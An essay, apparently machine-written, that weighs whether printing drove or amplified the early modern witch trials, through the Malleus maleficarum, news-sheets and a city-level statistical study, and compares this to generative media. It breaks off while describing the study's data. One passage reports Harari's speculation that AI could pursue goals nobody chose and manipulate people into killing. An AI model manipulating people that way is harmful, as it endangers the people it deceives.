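# Printing, the Witch Trials and Generative Media: Do New Media Cause Mass Persecution or Amplify It?

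## The witch trials, the press and the question of cause

Between about 1400 and 1750, courts across Europe tried roughly 100,000 people for witchcraft and put about half of them to death. Most of the trials came after Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz in the 1450s, and early printers sold manuals for finding and convicting witches. Writers have linked printing to the trials for more than a century. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in that link, because if printing contributed to tens of thousands of deaths, cheap machine-made text, pictures and video might do something similar.

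### How many, when and where

Nobody has a complete count because many court records have been lost. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) reports a consensus among historians that 100,000 to 110,000 people were tried and about half of them executed. Leeson and Russ also gathered records of more than 43,000 defendants in 21 countries. They estimate from the dates of those cases that 88% of the trials took place between 1520 and 1700, so 80,000 is a cautious figure for the number of people tried in those years. Prospect's review of the historian Ronald Hutton's *The Witch* gives a range of 40,000 to 60,000 legal executions.

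A figure of nine million deaths also circulates, but it is more than a hundred times too high. It dates from the eighteenth century, as Machielsen notes in *The War on Witchcraft*, and pagans, feminists and even Nazis later adopted it. Machielsen also objects to placing the hunts in the "Dark Ages". They belong to the early modern period, the age of the Reformation and the first printed books.

The trials were concentrated in time and place. About 60% of the defendants were tried between 1560 and 1630, and more than half lived within 300 miles of Strasbourg, an area that includes south-western Germany, Switzerland and eastern France. Spain, Italy and Portugal largely escaped. The historian Dillinger, in *Germany*, estimates that almost 25,000 people were executed in the German lands, about half the European total, though these lands held about a fifth of Europe's population. Three regions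 (the Moselle and Rhine, the south-west, and Franconia) account for 12,400 of those executions. Executions there came in two main waves, around 1590 and around 1630. About 80% of the German victims were women, but they came from every age group and social class.

The worst period of the witch trials began more than a hundred years after Gutenberg printed his first books, a delay that anyone who blames the press has to explain.

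### Harmful magic and the Devil's conspiracy

In a British Academy *Panel discussion*, Hutton counted at least four definitions of a witch in current use, including the modern one of an independent woman whom men punish for not fitting in. Two older ideas matter for the trials.

The older and more widespread idea is *maleficium*, harm done by magic, such as a sick child, dead cattle or hail on the vines. Most societies have recorded some such belief since ancient times. In Germany the main fear was weather magic. A hailstorm ruined everybody's crop, including the witch's, so a suspect could not defend herself by pointing out that her family had gone hungry too. As Dillinger observes, this made the witch the enemy of the whole village, and nobody could take her side.

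Learned churchmen developed the full theory of witchcraft, mainly in the fifteenth century. In this theory, a witch has made a pact with the Devil, has sex with a demon, flies by night and meets other witches at a gathering called the sabbath. Earlier church authorities had dismissed night flight as a delusion. Leeson and Russ trace the reversal through a 1398 declaration in which scholars at the University of Paris attributed witchcraft to contracts with Satan, and a 1484 papal bull against witches. The *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), Heinrich Kramer's Latin handbook for finding and trying witches, was first printed in 1486 or 1487.

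The difference between the two ideas mattered in court. The case against a woman accused of cursing a neighbour's cow could end with her. If she was accused of attending a sabbath, however, a judge who believed in sabbaths would want the names of the other people there, and torture could supply them.

Ordinary people could learn the theory without reading Latin. Dillinger describes how peasants and townspeople quickly picked up its basics from sermons and from confessions that officials read out before executions. They mixed it with what they already believed. In Saxon trials as early as 1536, a friendly household spirit in the shape of a dragon had become a demon lover. So print was one of several channels, and the spoken ones could carry the same ideas to people who never owned a book.

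### Courts, panics and persecutions

Courts ordered the great majority of the European killings. Someone made a complaint, officials arrested and questioned the suspect, and a court passed sentence. In Germany these were secular courts. Dillinger points out that laymen staffed them and applied secular law, even in lands ruled by Catholic prince-bishops. Many of the courts sat in such lands, which has led people to blame the Inquisition. The Inquisition operated in Spain, Italy and Portugal, which had few witch trials.

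Unlike mobs, courts could also let people go. Württemberg executed about a third of its accused, the county of Hohenberg 76%, and the archbishop's territory of Trier almost 90%. Gaskill's *Unnatural Rebellion* describes a case of mob justice in the highlands of Papua New Guinea in 2015, when villagers accused four women of causing a measles epidemic by witchcraft and condemned them to death. A police commander arrived by helicopter and rescued them, but six months later ten armed men came back looking for one of the four. The state tried to stop the killing in that case, but in early modern Germany the state carried it out, so whatever changed the minds of judges and princes mattered more than it would have in a lynching.

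A panic is a rapid spread of fear and accusation out of proportion to any real threat. A persecution is organised harm by courts, officials or crowds to people singled out as members of a hated or feared group. A panic may or may not lead to a persecution.

Diederich Flade, a rich and unpopular judge in Trier, faced both panic and persecution. Rumour against him was so strong that children followed him in the street shouting "wizard". The panic could have gone no further, but in 1589 the authorities executed him, although he had himself sent several witches to the stake.

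Whole territories differed in the same way. Hohenberg, with about 15,000 inhabitants, burned about 440 people, or roughly one in 34. Neighbouring Württemberg, with about 430,000 inhabitants, executed about 180, or roughly one in 2,400. These rates are crude because the deaths fell over several generations, but the gap is about seventyfold and would remain large even with substantial error. Trier executed about 700 people, while the neighbouring Palatinate held no witch trials. These neighbours faced comparable social and economic conditions but, on Dillinger's account, differed in how they ran their governments and courts.

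Some people at the time doubted that belief in witchcraft justified executions. Machielsen quotes the French essayist Michel de Montaigne, who met a group of convicted witches while travelling in Germany and came away unconvinced. Montaigne wrote that to roast a man alive on such grounds was to put "a very high price on one's conjectures". In the Middle Ages, church authorities long declined to act on popular fear of witches. Leeson and Russ argue that belief in witches was common then and that people wanted prosecutions so much that Pope Alexander IV had to issue a ruling in 1258 to prevent them.

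### What movable type changed

Before about 1450, scribes in Europe copied books by hand, and each copy took as long as the first. Printers instead set a page in reusable metal letters, inked it and pressed sheet after sheet against it. Setting the type was slow and expensive, but each further copy then cost little more than the paper, ink and labor needed to print it, so the price per copy fell as the print run grew. A workshop could produce hundreds of copies in the time a scribe needed for a few.

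Printing also avoided the errors and changes that scribes introduced when copying, so two judges in distant cities who owned the same edition had the same words on the same page. It made short formats possible too, above all the news-sheet (in German, *Neue Zeitung*), a cheap report of a single event that printers sold on its own.

Publishers Weekly (2023) dates Gutenberg's Bible to 1454. Wink (2025), in notes on the book discussed below, records an estimate of more than 12 million volumes printed in Europe between then and 1500, against 11 million produced in the previous thousand years. The yearly average rose from 11,000 to about 260,000. These averages exaggerate the increase, because scribes had already sped up in the later Middle Ages, but it was still very large. Most Europeans could not read these books, so print reached them when somebody read aloud or preached.

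### Harari's argument and a reply

The best-known recent version of the case against the press comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. He summarised the argument in a PBS interview, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). Information, he argues, mostly serves to connect people, and fictions do this more easily than truth, which is rare and hard to establish. When information becomes easier to produce, the result is therefore mostly more junk. Early publishers wanted sales, much as social media companies want engagement. Copernicus's astronomy, full of calculations, hardly sold, while manuals about a Satanic conspiracy among the neighbours sold very well, and the hunts that followed were "ignited in part by the print revolution". Reliable knowledge came almost two centuries later, with institutions, such as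 scientific associations, that could sort good information from bad.

Harari says the algorithms that decide what people see on social media behave just like those first publishers. AI goes further, he argues, because it can pursue goals by means that nobody chose for it. In *Nexus* he imagines computers that could kill people without robots, since "they could manipulate human beings to pull the trigger".

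Others have stated the historical claim more strongly. The reviewer for the Taipei Times (2024) summarised the book as arguing that Kramer's manual would not have travelled far without the press, and that its spread across Europe stoked a frenzy. An article from Religion News Service compares the manual's success to a viral conspiracy theory. Blame for the manual goes back at least to 1896, when the German historian Sigmund Riezler called the *Malleus* "the maddest yet the most damaging book in world ..." (quoted in Sharpe, 2007, *Malevolent manual for bloodshed and torture*).

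Harari claims less than that. He qualifies his claim with "in part", and according to Wink's notes he holds that print accelerated both the scientific revolution and the witch hunts but caused neither. He blames Facebook's algorithms for spreading hatred in Myanmar of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the army and others killed or drove out between 2016 and 2018, but in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2024) he grants that deep hatred of them existed long before. He also warns against technological determinism, the idea that a given technology can lead to only one outcome.

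Two weaknesses remain. He told PBS that people in medieval Europe "didn't care so much about witches", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a thirteenth-century pope had to restrain prosecutions. And his modern example concerns algorithms that selected among posts written by people. Synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video that generative AI produces, lowers the cost of making material, whereas a recommendation algorithm determines who sees it.

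*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a sceptical review in the American magazine Reason, criticises Harari for skipping causes that do not fit his argument. His account of the fall of the Roman Republic, for instance, leaves out failed land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer explains belief in conspiracy theories by predisposition, a readiness to believe or to hate that existed before the new medium. QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, won over people already inclined to believe such things. In the reviewer's view, its success does not show that AI could win over nearly everybody, because most people's beliefs are harder to change than Harari supposes.

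The reviewer does not discuss the witch trials, and the argument works differently there. Nearly everyone in a sixteenth-century village was inclined to believe in witches, so print hardly needed to persuade them. Only the few people who could order an arrest had to change their minds. If print did its damage by reaching them, evidence that the general public is hard to persuade does not settle much about print's role in the trials.

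### Driver, amplifier or carrier

"Print fuelled the witch hunts" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different expectations.

A driver is a cause without which the persecution would not have happened, or would have been far smaller. An amplifier makes a persecution larger, faster or wider when it already has other causes, such as crop failure, weak courts or confessional conflict (rivalry and war between Catholics and Protestants or between Protestant churches). Print may also have been only a carrier, meaning that printers reported trials without causing any.

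| If print was a... | Dates | Places | Scale | Matching expectation for synthetic media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | Large hunts begin only after printed witch literature arrives, and rise and fall with it | No large hunts beyond the reach of print, however bad the harvests or the religious strife | Size follows the quantity of print | Persecutions appear where there was little earlier hostility, soon after the tools do |
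| Amplifier | Hunts can predate print, and surge when print meets some other cause | Hunts need the other cause; among places that share it, those with more print suffer more | Print multiplies what the other causes produce | Violence gets worse where hatred and weak protection already exist, and calm places stay calm |
| Carrier | Printed reports follow trials | Reports come from wherever trials happen | Same number of victims with or without print | Fakes multiply during unrest, but attacks are no more numerous than rumour and old photographs would have produced |

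Some facts already bear on the first row. Persecutions began in Switzerland early in the fifteenth century, before there was a press, so print cannot have started witch-hunting. The long delay before 1560 also counts against a simple version of the driver thesis, though a defender could answer that a doctrine needs time to pass from books into law faculties and courts. Spain and Italy had printers but few witch trials, which shows that print was not enough by itself. This is weaker evidence against the thesis than it looks, because a driver in the sense above only has to be necessary, as oxygen is to a fire. Refuting the thesis would require finding large hunts in places print had not reached.

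The line between driver and amplifier is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose other causes alone would have produced C deaths and print multiplied them by m, for a total of m × C. If m was 1, print was a carrier and added no deaths. If m was 2, print was an amplifier, but it would still account for 25,000 of some 50,000 executions. If m was 10, it would account for 45,000, and "driver" would be the fair word.

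According to a statistical study of print and trials, quoted in Cosmos, the press did not originate the elaborated theory of witchcraft but "fostered its spread". On this account, print amplified an idea. But if a distant town would never have held a trial without that idea, print was close to being a driver of the killing there.

The amplifier and carrier views are the hardest to separate. On either view, we would expect plenty of printed matter about witches when and where there were many trials, because a trial is good business for a printer. A correlation between the two therefore doesn't help. We can distinguish the views by checking whether the books came before or after the trials, and by comparing places that differed only in their access to print. The same goes for a fake video that circulates during a riot. We would expect to find it there on either view, so the useful comparison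 is with a similar, equally angry town where the video never circulated.

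## What the printing record shows: manuals, news-sheets and dates

Printers dated many of their books and courts dated their sentences, so the simplest way to check the role of print is to compare the dates. Writers who blame the press are usually thinking of Heinrich Kramer's *Malleus maleficarum*, a long Latin treatise for preachers and judges. Ordinary Germans were far more likely to read or hear about witches through cheap news-sheets, which printers began to sell decades later.

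### Kramer's defeat at Innsbruck and the book that followed

Kramer (about 1430 to 1505), who also used the Latin name Institoris, was a Dominican friar and an inquisitor, a judge whom the pope appointed to hunt heretics. In 1484 he investigated a hailstorm near Ravensburg in southern Germany. *The media representation of the crime of witchcraft in early modern Germany* (Warfield, 2013) retells the case from Kramer's own account. Two women, Agnes the bath keeper and Anna of Mindelheim, each confessed under what Kramer called "the lightest torture" to pouring water into a hole and stirring it in the Devil's name, and the authorities burned them both.

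Kramer's next case was in Innsbruck, where he charged eight women in late 1485. One of them, Helena Scheuberin, the wife of a prosperous townsman, had avoided his sermons and spoken against them. According to *The Hammer of Witches*, Mackay's 2009 translation of the *Malleus*, the local bishop, George of Brixen, took over the proceedings and let them lapse. In February 1486 the bishop wrote to demand that Kramer leave the diocese. By then Kramer had given him a memorandum on how to try witches, much of which reappears in the *Malleus*.

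*The Bestselling Demonologist*, a 2020 chapter on Kramer, estimates that he wrote the *Malleus* in about nine months in 1486, after the fiasco at Innsbruck had taught him that inquisitors could not pursue witches without firm support from secular rulers. Mackay finds it hard to imagine anyone finishing so long a book in a few months, and suggests that Kramer added the Innsbruck stories to an older draft. Either way, Peter Drach, a printer in Speyer, was sending out copies by February 1487 and probably by December 1486.

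The book has three parts. In the first, Kramer argues that witchcraft is real and that it requires a witch, a demon and God's permission. He uses the university format of the "disputed question", in which a writer lists the arguments for a wrong answer, gives the right one and then refutes the arguments. The second part describes what witches supposedly do, such as having sex with demons, causing hailstorms and murdering infants, and the remedies that the Church allowed. The third is a guide to legal procedure that covers opening a case, witnesses, torture and a long list of possible sentences.

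Very little of the *Malleus* was new. Kramer cites 78 authors and anonymous works, but Mackay traces most of the text to three earlier Dominicans. Thomas Aquinas supplied the theory, Johannes Nider, who collected stories about Swiss witches in the 1430s, supplied many of the examples, and Nicholas Eymeric's fourteenth-century handbook for inquisitors supplied the procedure. Kramer meant the procedural section for secular judges, but he followed Eymeric's church procedure so closely that Mackay wonders how useful they would have found it. This weakens the idea that the *Malleus* spread trials mainly by teaching courts how to run them.

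Kramer broke with tradition on what witches could really do, as the historian Wolfgang Behringer and the legal scholar Günter Jerouschek explain in their introduction to *Der Hexenhammer*, the 2000 German translation of his book. Since Augustine, most theologians had held that magic had no power of its own, and church law agreed. Kramer replied that the old rules no longer applied, because a new sect had arisen whose members really flew and really did harm. He dated its rise to about 1400 and took it as a sign that the world was ending. On this view, a ruler who spared witches was provoking God. The message suited a time of hardship. Chronicles from southern Germany record steep prices in 1480, a very wet year and poor harvests in 1481, and epidemics between 1482 and 1484 that killed up to a third of the people in many towns.

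### Endorsements and readers

Two documents at the front of the book gave it an official look. One is the papal bull of December 1484, in which Pope Innocent VIII described the harm that witches were doing in Germany and overrode objections to the work of Kramer and a fellow inquisitor, Jacob Sprenger. Papal clerks normally copied the background section of a bull from the petitioner's request, so the description of witches was Kramer's own. The bull also could not have approved the book, which came out two years later. The other document is an approbation, a certificate of sound doctrine, from members of the theology faculty at Cologne. It is dated 19 May 1487, months after Drach began selling the book. According to the Incunabula Short Title Catalogue's *Malleus maleficarum* entry, some copies of the first edition have three extra leaves, from another printer, that contain both texts. Later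 editions included them from the start.

Historians disagree about whether the Cologne certificate is genuine. Around 1900 Joseph Hansen argued that the proceedings were defective, because the notary recorded that he had left partway through and a later source reported that two of the professors denied taking part. According to Sharpe, most scholars came to regard the certificate as a forgery. Jerouschek and Behringer also think that Kramer falsely named Sprenger as co-author. Mackay rejects both charges. He argues that a forger would hardly have recorded the flaws in his own document, and that Sprenger, a Cologne professor, would soon have heard about a false claim of authorship. From 1487, buyers saw the names of a pope and a respected faculty at the front of the book and had no way to tell whether the certificate was genuine.

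Those buyers knew Latin. Warfield notes that nobody published a full translation into any living language while the trials lasted. Theologians and lawyers all over Europe could therefore use the *Malleus*, and hardly anyone else could.

### Editions and trials side by side

Bibliographers count 28 or 29 editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*. One common count has 14 by 1520, none for the next half-century, and 15 more between 1574 and 1620. Jerouschek and Behringer count 13 before the end of 1523 and date the last to 1669. Several early copies have no place or year, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The gap is clear in the list of copies in Standard Ebooks' *A Note Upon the Bibliography of the Malleus Maleficarum*, which has nothing between Cologne in 1520 and Venice in 1574.

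| Period | Editions of the *Malleus* | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1400–1486 | None | Begin around Lake Geneva, then reach northern Spain, southern France, northern Italy, Burgundy, Alsace and Lorraine |
| 1486–1520 | 14 | Rise in the Trier region in the 1490s |
| 1521–1573 | None | Fall during the early Reformation, then revive in the 1560s |
| 1574–1620 | 15 | First great German wave, around 1590; further hunts in the 1610s |
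| After 1620 | Very few; the last dated 1669 | Second great German wave, around 1630, then decline |

In the middle rows, both printing and trials fall away and later return, but the trials returned first. On 3 August 1562 a severe hailstorm hit the small territory of Wiesensteig in south-western Germany. Its ruler, Count Ulrich von Helfenstein, ordered arrests within days, and by the end of 1563 his court had put 67 women to death. That was more than ten years before the Venice edition and 17 years before the first new edition in Germany, which a Frankfurt printer issued in 1580. Publishers seem to have been responding to a market that the hunts had revived, rather than print driving the revival. The new editions also differed from the earlier ones, because printers now sold the *Malleus* as the first item in a large collection of witchcraft treatises.

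Copies of Kramer's book were still available during the gap in printing, however. Jerouschek and Behringer estimate, generously, that the early editions came to 10,000 copies, enough to stock every monastic, princely, town and university library in Latin Christendom, with some left over for private scholars. A judge in 1562 who wanted to read the book could probably have found a copy. The gap therefore shows that few new buyers wanted it between 1520 and 1574, but not that people had stopped using it.

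Geography poses more problems for the thesis that printing drove the witch trials, because a city could print the *Malleus* repeatedly without hunting witches. Nuremberg printers issued it in 1494, 1496 and 1519, and Kramer wrote a handbook on witch trials for the city council in 1491, yet Nuremberg executed no witches before 1659. Venetian printers produced the editions of 1574 and 1576, when inquisitors in Italy had largely stopped executing witches.

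This argument is also limited because the place of printing is only a rough guide to where people read a book. Publishers sold Latin books across Europe, and Drach's customers did not all live in Speyer. The statistical study of 553 cities, which uses editions of the *Malleus*, has the same problem.

### Mass persecution without a press

The first witch hunts took place around Lake Geneva, in Savoy, Piedmont, the Dauphiné and the Swiss territories of Valais, Vaud and Bern. Judges there were combining heresy trials with sorcery trials in the decades around 1400, two or three generations before Kramer wrote. By the 1430s clergymen in the region were writing treatises on the new crime. These circulated in manuscript, and only Nider's reached print before the *Malleus*. Jerouschek and Behringer add that the *Malleus* made no visible difference to the trials in this area when it appeared.

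An earlier persecution had spread across part of the same region much faster. In 1348, as the plague advanced, people accused Jews of poisoning wells. That September, officials of the Count of Savoy tortured Jewish prisoners at the castle of Chillon, on Lake Geneva, until they confessed to a plot. The castellan sent copies of the confessions to Strasbourg, and town councils wrote to one another for information. The council of Cologne urged Strasbourg to be cautious. Basel burned its Jews in January 1349. Strasbourg followed in February, after the guilds overthrew a council that tried to protect the Jews, and before the plague reached the city. By 1351 crowds and town governments had destroyed some two hundred Jewish communities, most of them in German-speaking lands.

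Five months passed between the Chillon confessions and the Strasbourg burning. Handwritten letters were enough to spread the accusation because it had to reach only a few officials and guild leaders in each town. Torture had produced what looked like proof of a conspiracy, much as it would in the witch trials. Jerouschek and Behringer note that the fifteenth-century inventors of the witches' conspiracy borrowed parts of it from anti-Jewish ideas, including the words "synagogue" and "sabbath" for the witches' meetings.

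The massacres of Jews prove that a mass persecution did not need a press, but we cannot infer from them how many witches would have died without one. Print might have mattered more in the witch trials. Jews were a visible minority whom Christians had hated for centuries, so an attacker in 1349 already knew whom to attack. A witch could be any neighbour. The members of a court had to believe that a hidden sect of witches existed before they could look for it, and a learned book might help to persuade them.

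### Why historians disagree about the *Malleus*

Jerouschek and Behringer call the *Malleus* the central book in the history of European witch persecution. They write that almost everyone who favoured the hunts appealed to it and almost every opponent attacked it. They also say that it did not start the hunts, and that regional studies have given it a smaller role than earlier historians did.

Sharpe reports that both recent English translators, Mackay and P. G. Maxwell-Stuart, found that the *Malleus* did little to stir up witch-hunting. Sharpe's own research suggests that its importance in Protestant England was minimal. His report is fair to one part of Mackay's view, but Mackay also gives the book a large indirect role. In his 2009 introduction, Mackay credits it with a major part in the persecutions because it persuaded educated people to accept the elaborated theory of witchcraft. He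 argues that later writers such as Jean Bodin and Martin Del Rio could whip up the frenzy only because Kramer had already changed how their readers thought about magic.

So the disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect. Few trials are known to have begun because somebody had read Kramer. The book may have greatly influenced what an educated judge in 1590 took for granted, but this effect is very hard to separate from the influence of Nider, the preachers and the trials themselves.

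The best evidence for a direct effect comes from the Trier region. The historian Walter Rummel, whose work Jerouschek and Behringer summarise, found a clear rise in prosecutions in the Saar and Moselle area in the 1490s. He also found a local chronicle in which certain churchmen were relieved to read the *Malleus*. They had wanted to join their peasants in pursuing witches, but traditional theology and church law gave them no grounds until Kramer supplied them. This evidence covers only one region, and the book did not create the demand for prosecutions, since the peasants already wanted them. But it seems to have removed the obstacle, and if those trials would otherwise not have happened, it was close to being a driver of them.

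If judges were working from the *Malleus*, they ignored much of what was distinctive in it. Kramer was preoccupied with impotence and with witches who stole men's penises, but Jerouschek and Behringer note that neither became important in later trials. He devoted two chapters to midwives who killed newborn babies, but courts prosecuted very few midwives. Belief in the sabbath did most to enlarge hunts, and writers in the 1430s had stressed it more than Kramer did.

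### Bodin, Binsfeld, Del Rio and the law

Print could still be blamed on the grounds that later authors and lawyers carried Kramer's ideas into the courts, and there is some good evidence for this. In about 1511 Christoph Tengler added a chapter on witches to his father's popular legal handbook, the *Layenspiegel*, and based it explicitly on the *Malleus*. Bodin, a French lawyer and one of the century's best-known political theorists, published *De la démonomanie des sorciers* in 1580. It went through at least 23 editions, and a German translation came out within a year. Warfield reports that lawyers may have cited it in witch trials more often than the *Malleus*. Del Rio, a Jesuit, published his *Disquisitiones magicae* in 1599 and 1600. It reached 26 editions, and Jerouschek and Behringer judge that it built on Kramer's theory.

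The legal evidence for the influence of the *Malleus* is much weaker. The drafters of the *Carolina*, the Holy Roman Empire's criminal code of 1532, passed over the book and concentrated on the older offence of *maleficium*. Lawyers in France, Bavaria and Tyrol were wary of Kramer's conclusions. Protestant authorities in Saxony, Württemberg, Geneva and the Palatinate either rejected the *Malleus* as popish or cited it reluctantly. In 1536 the governing council of the Spanish Inquisition ruled that it was not an authority, and from then on the Inquisition suppressed the witch hunts that ordinary Spaniards wanted. All these authorities had access to the book, but whether it led to trials depended on what they decided to do with it.

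The dates also fit this argument poorly. Bodin's book appeared 18 years after the first arrests at Wiesensteig. In 1589, in the middle of the Trier hunt, Peter Binsfeld, an auxiliary bishop there, published a treatise on the confessions of witches. The Trier authorities executed the judge Diederich Flade the same year. Binsfeld defended the practice of believing people who named other witches under torture. His book cannot have started the hunt it defended, but a German edition published in Munich in 1592 could carry the reasoning of Trier's judges to Bavaria. Nicolas Rémy published his treatise in 1595, after he had tried witches as a judge in Lorraine.

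This pattern is consistent with print amplifying the persecution. Courts extracted confessions, an official turned them into a printed argument, and officials elsewhere could use it in new trials. To call print a driver, we would also need to show that the revival of the 1560s would have died out without these books, and we can't establish that from publication dates.

### What the news-sheets contained

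Warfield made the first systematic study of German news reports about witches, the kind of cheap print that villagers were most likely to see or hear. She searched for reports of actual cases between 1533 and 1669, leaving out general treatises, and found 70. Of the 61 she analysed, 46 were pamphlets of four or more pages and 15 were broadsheets, single sheets that usually carried a picture. They came from 28 towns, led by Augsburg with ten and Cologne with six. Two earlier historians had put the surviving total at 120, but neither published a list.

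Seventy reports in 137 years is a small number, about one every two years. Most print runs are unknown, but a pedlar in the eastern Netherlands ordered 1,000 copies of a song sheet in 1566. If every witch report had a run of that size, the total would be 70,000 copies for a German population of about 16 million. The real total was certainly higher, because people threw cheap sheets away and whole editions must have vanished.

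A single copy could reach a crowd, though. Almost half the reports were in rhyme so that people could sing them to a familiar tune, and at least eight used the same hymn, "Come unto me, says the Son of God". Street sellers sang the reports they sold. Of the 61 reports, 27 had pictures for people who could not read.

The pictures could contradict the text. The earliest examples come from a treatise by the lawyer Ulrich Molitor, first published in 1489, which went through 39 editions by 1669, more editions than the *Malleus*. Molitor argued that witches could not really fly or raise storms, but the woodcuts in his book showed them doing both. News-sheet artists later drew on this stock of images. A broadsheet of about 1630, reproduced in *See How the Satanic Witches Gather* (German History in Documents and Images), shows naked witches at a sabbath, flying, controlling the weather and cooking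 children. The artist adapted it from an engraving by Nicolaes de Clerck.

Sixteenth-century reporters mentioned weather magic more often than any other crime, in more than twenty reports. Learned writers gave it much less space. Kramer's chapter on it is short, and Bodin dealt with it alongside illness and the killing of animals. Reports of weather magic sold because the years from 1560 to 1630 were among the harshest of the Little Ice Age, a long period of cold and unstable weather. Warfield points out that reporters also increasingly described witches making storms in groups.

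The moral of the stories changed as well. Two reports from 1576 on witches in the Breisgau, in south-western Germany, described the bad weather as God's punishment for everyone's sins, including the reader's own swearing and drunkenness. A report from 1596 instead blamed the witches, claiming that their mere existence angered God and that the remedy was to get rid of them. Some writers addressed the authorities directly. A Cologne report of 1589 ended with a call for readers to pray that God would give rulers the courage to "wholly prosecute and uproot all witches".

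*The Witch and the Weather* (2019), an article on the same kind of reports, goes further and argues that bad weather did not lead to prosecutions by itself, and that the news reports helped to generate and shape the fear that linked the two. This is plausible, since nothing about a hailstorm itself points to a witch. But villagers had blamed witches for hail long before there were news-sheets, as the Ravensburg case shows, and a printer who wanted to sell to frightened farmers would have written the same things whether or not they made the farmers more frightened. Warfield says in her thesis that the effect of the reports on belief in witches is impossible to establish.

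### Did the reports come before or after the trials?

News-sheets generally came out after the trials, because they reported events that had already happened. In October 1555 the authorities at Derenburg, in the Harz mountains, burned three women and beheaded the husband of one of them, and a Nuremberg printer sold an illustrated broadsheet on the case. A pamphlet on Wiesensteig came out in 1563, after the executions there. Another, from 1571, reported the burning of witches in September 1570 at Schlettstadt, Kramer's home town.

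Warfield found that witch trials and printed reports of them both rose steeply in the 1580s and 1590s, as we would expect if print helped spread the trials. Reports of other crimes also increased in the 1570s and 1580s, so part of the rise reflects a growing trade in sensational news of every kind. After 1600, witch trials and reports of them diverged. Only 21 of the 61 reports come from the seventeenth century, although one of the two great waves of executions in Germany fell around 1630. Regular newspapers were by then competing with the reports, but Behringer found that newspapers usually avoided local trials for fear of the censor. If the size of a hunt had depended on this kind of print, the wave around 1630 should have been much smaller than the other.

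However, a report printed after one trial still appeared before many others. A collection of witchcraft texts reprinted the Schlettstadt pamphlet in 1586, as the great hunts were getting under way, so readers encountered a case from 1570 as a warning for their own time. In 1590 a pamphlet called the *Erweytterte Unholden Zeyttung* ("Enlarged Witch News") gathered arrests and burnings from many parts of southern Germany. Someone in a town with no trials could learn from it that many neighbouring towns were holding them. The same pamphlet could therefore report persecution in one town and amplify it in another, and its publication date cannot rule out either role.

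Some reports were not based on any recent trial. Warfield compared several with court papers and earlier books, and found that writers had copied stories from older reports, from Bodin and from Kramer, and sold them as current news. She matched one report of 1581 to a weather story in the *Malleus*. Reports of real events could also be inaccurate, since one of the Breisgau reports put the number of witches at 136 and the other at 55.

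Other reporters were careful with the text. In 1669 the Augsburg printer Elias Wellhöffer published a broadsheet on Anna Ebelerin, whom the city had just executed. Warfield found that the text copied the entry in the council's punishment book almost word for word, but the woodcuts came from broadsheets that Wellhöffer had issued in 1654 and 1666 about other people's crimes.

Ideas also passed quickly from one printed work to another. After Bodin's book of 1580, more reports described the Devil's body as ice-cold during sex and told of mothers who gave him their daughters, both of which appear in Bodin. After the first printed story of Doctor Faust in 1587, more witches in the reports signed written contracts with the Devil. There is much weaker evidence that ideas passed from print to the courts. The news-sheets were full of murderous midwives, as the *Malleus* had been, but midwives rarely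 came to trial. That counts against the idea that people chose whom to accuse based on what they read or heard sung.

At least one government evidently expected the reports to cause trouble. In 1627 the Nuremberg city council confiscated every copy of the *Druten Zeitung* ("Witch News"), a pamphlet on sale in the city about the hunts in the nearby bishoprics of Bamberg and Würzburg. The lack of executions in Nuremberg doesn't prove that censorship worked, because a council willing to seize such a pamphlet was probably also unwilling to put witches on trial, whatever people were reading.

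### Readers and judges

Publication records end with the printer or, at best, the bookseller, so they give a fair idea of what was on sale but almost none of who read it. Marginal notes help a little. Successive readers annotated the Göttingen copy of the first edition of the *Malleus* over several decades, and many other surviving copies show heavy use. Jerouschek and Behringer recommend a systematic study of owners' names, dedications and notes in the remaining copies, which could at least establish whether judges owned the book or whether it mostly sat in monasteries. But the notes would not show whether a reader agreed with the book, and a judge who agreed might never have had a witchcraft case to try.

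The evidence for the news-sheets is even thinner. Almost nine in ten have no named author, and hardly any buyers are known. One known buyer, the Zurich pastor Johann Wick, was an educated collector, and reports were affordable but not especially cheap, so the audience was not confined to the poor. Warfield could trace a few reports back to the trials they drew on. To connect a report to a new accusation, a historian would need a witness or judge who told the court what he had read or heard a pedlar sing.

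## A statistical test of print across 553 cities

Judges seldom told a court what they had read, so some researchers look for the influence of print in the dates and places of many trials. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), tested whether cities became more likely to hold their first witch trial after printers issued new editions of the *Malleus maleficarum*. They found that the odds rose by about 30%, and several newspapers and magazines reported that the press had fuelled the hunts. But the yearly risk of a first trial was very small to begin with, and cities near the presses were no more likely to start holding trials than distant ones, so the evidence for the influence of print comes only from the dates.

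### Changing one's mind before changing one's conduct

The three social scientists call their theory ideational diffusion, meaning the spread of a new interpretation of the social world from its source to other places. People first adopt the new belief and then act on it, whereas a shopkeeper who matches a rival's price can copy him without changing his mind. A magistrate might have thought a local healer was a harmless eccentric. Once he accepted the elaborated theory of witchcraft, he would see her as part of a conspiracy that he had a duty to destroy.

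Doten-Snitker and colleagues divide the process into three stages. At first only a few theologians and inquisitors hold the idea. Books, travellers and new officials then carry it to leading men in various towns, some of which hold trials. Finally, neighbouring towns see the trials and begin their own. The researchers expect this to take years, because witch-hunting was expensive and could bring unrest. An official who found the idea convincing might still wait for a similar town to go first. This makes the process slower than an epidemic, where one exposure can be enough.

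The theory led them to predict that cities would be more likely to hold trials if they were closer in time and space to the publication of the *Malleus*, closer to other trials, or better connected by trade. The researchers asked whether printed manuals made witch-hunting spread further. They did not try to prove that books started the persecution, or that religious conflict and weak government were unimportant.

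### Cities, years and first trials

The sample consists of 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, each with an estimated population of at least 2,000. The Empire suits the test because no central ruler decided whether cities should hunt witches, so their behaviour varied widely. The trial data come from Leeson and Russ's collection, and the book data come from the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of early printed works. The catalogue ends in 1650, so the statistical model covers 1400 to 1650, although the trial data continue to 1679.

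Each observation is one city in one year, scored 1 if the city held its first recorded witch trial that year and 0 if it did not. The data exclude each city's years after its first trial, which leaves 125,163 city-years.

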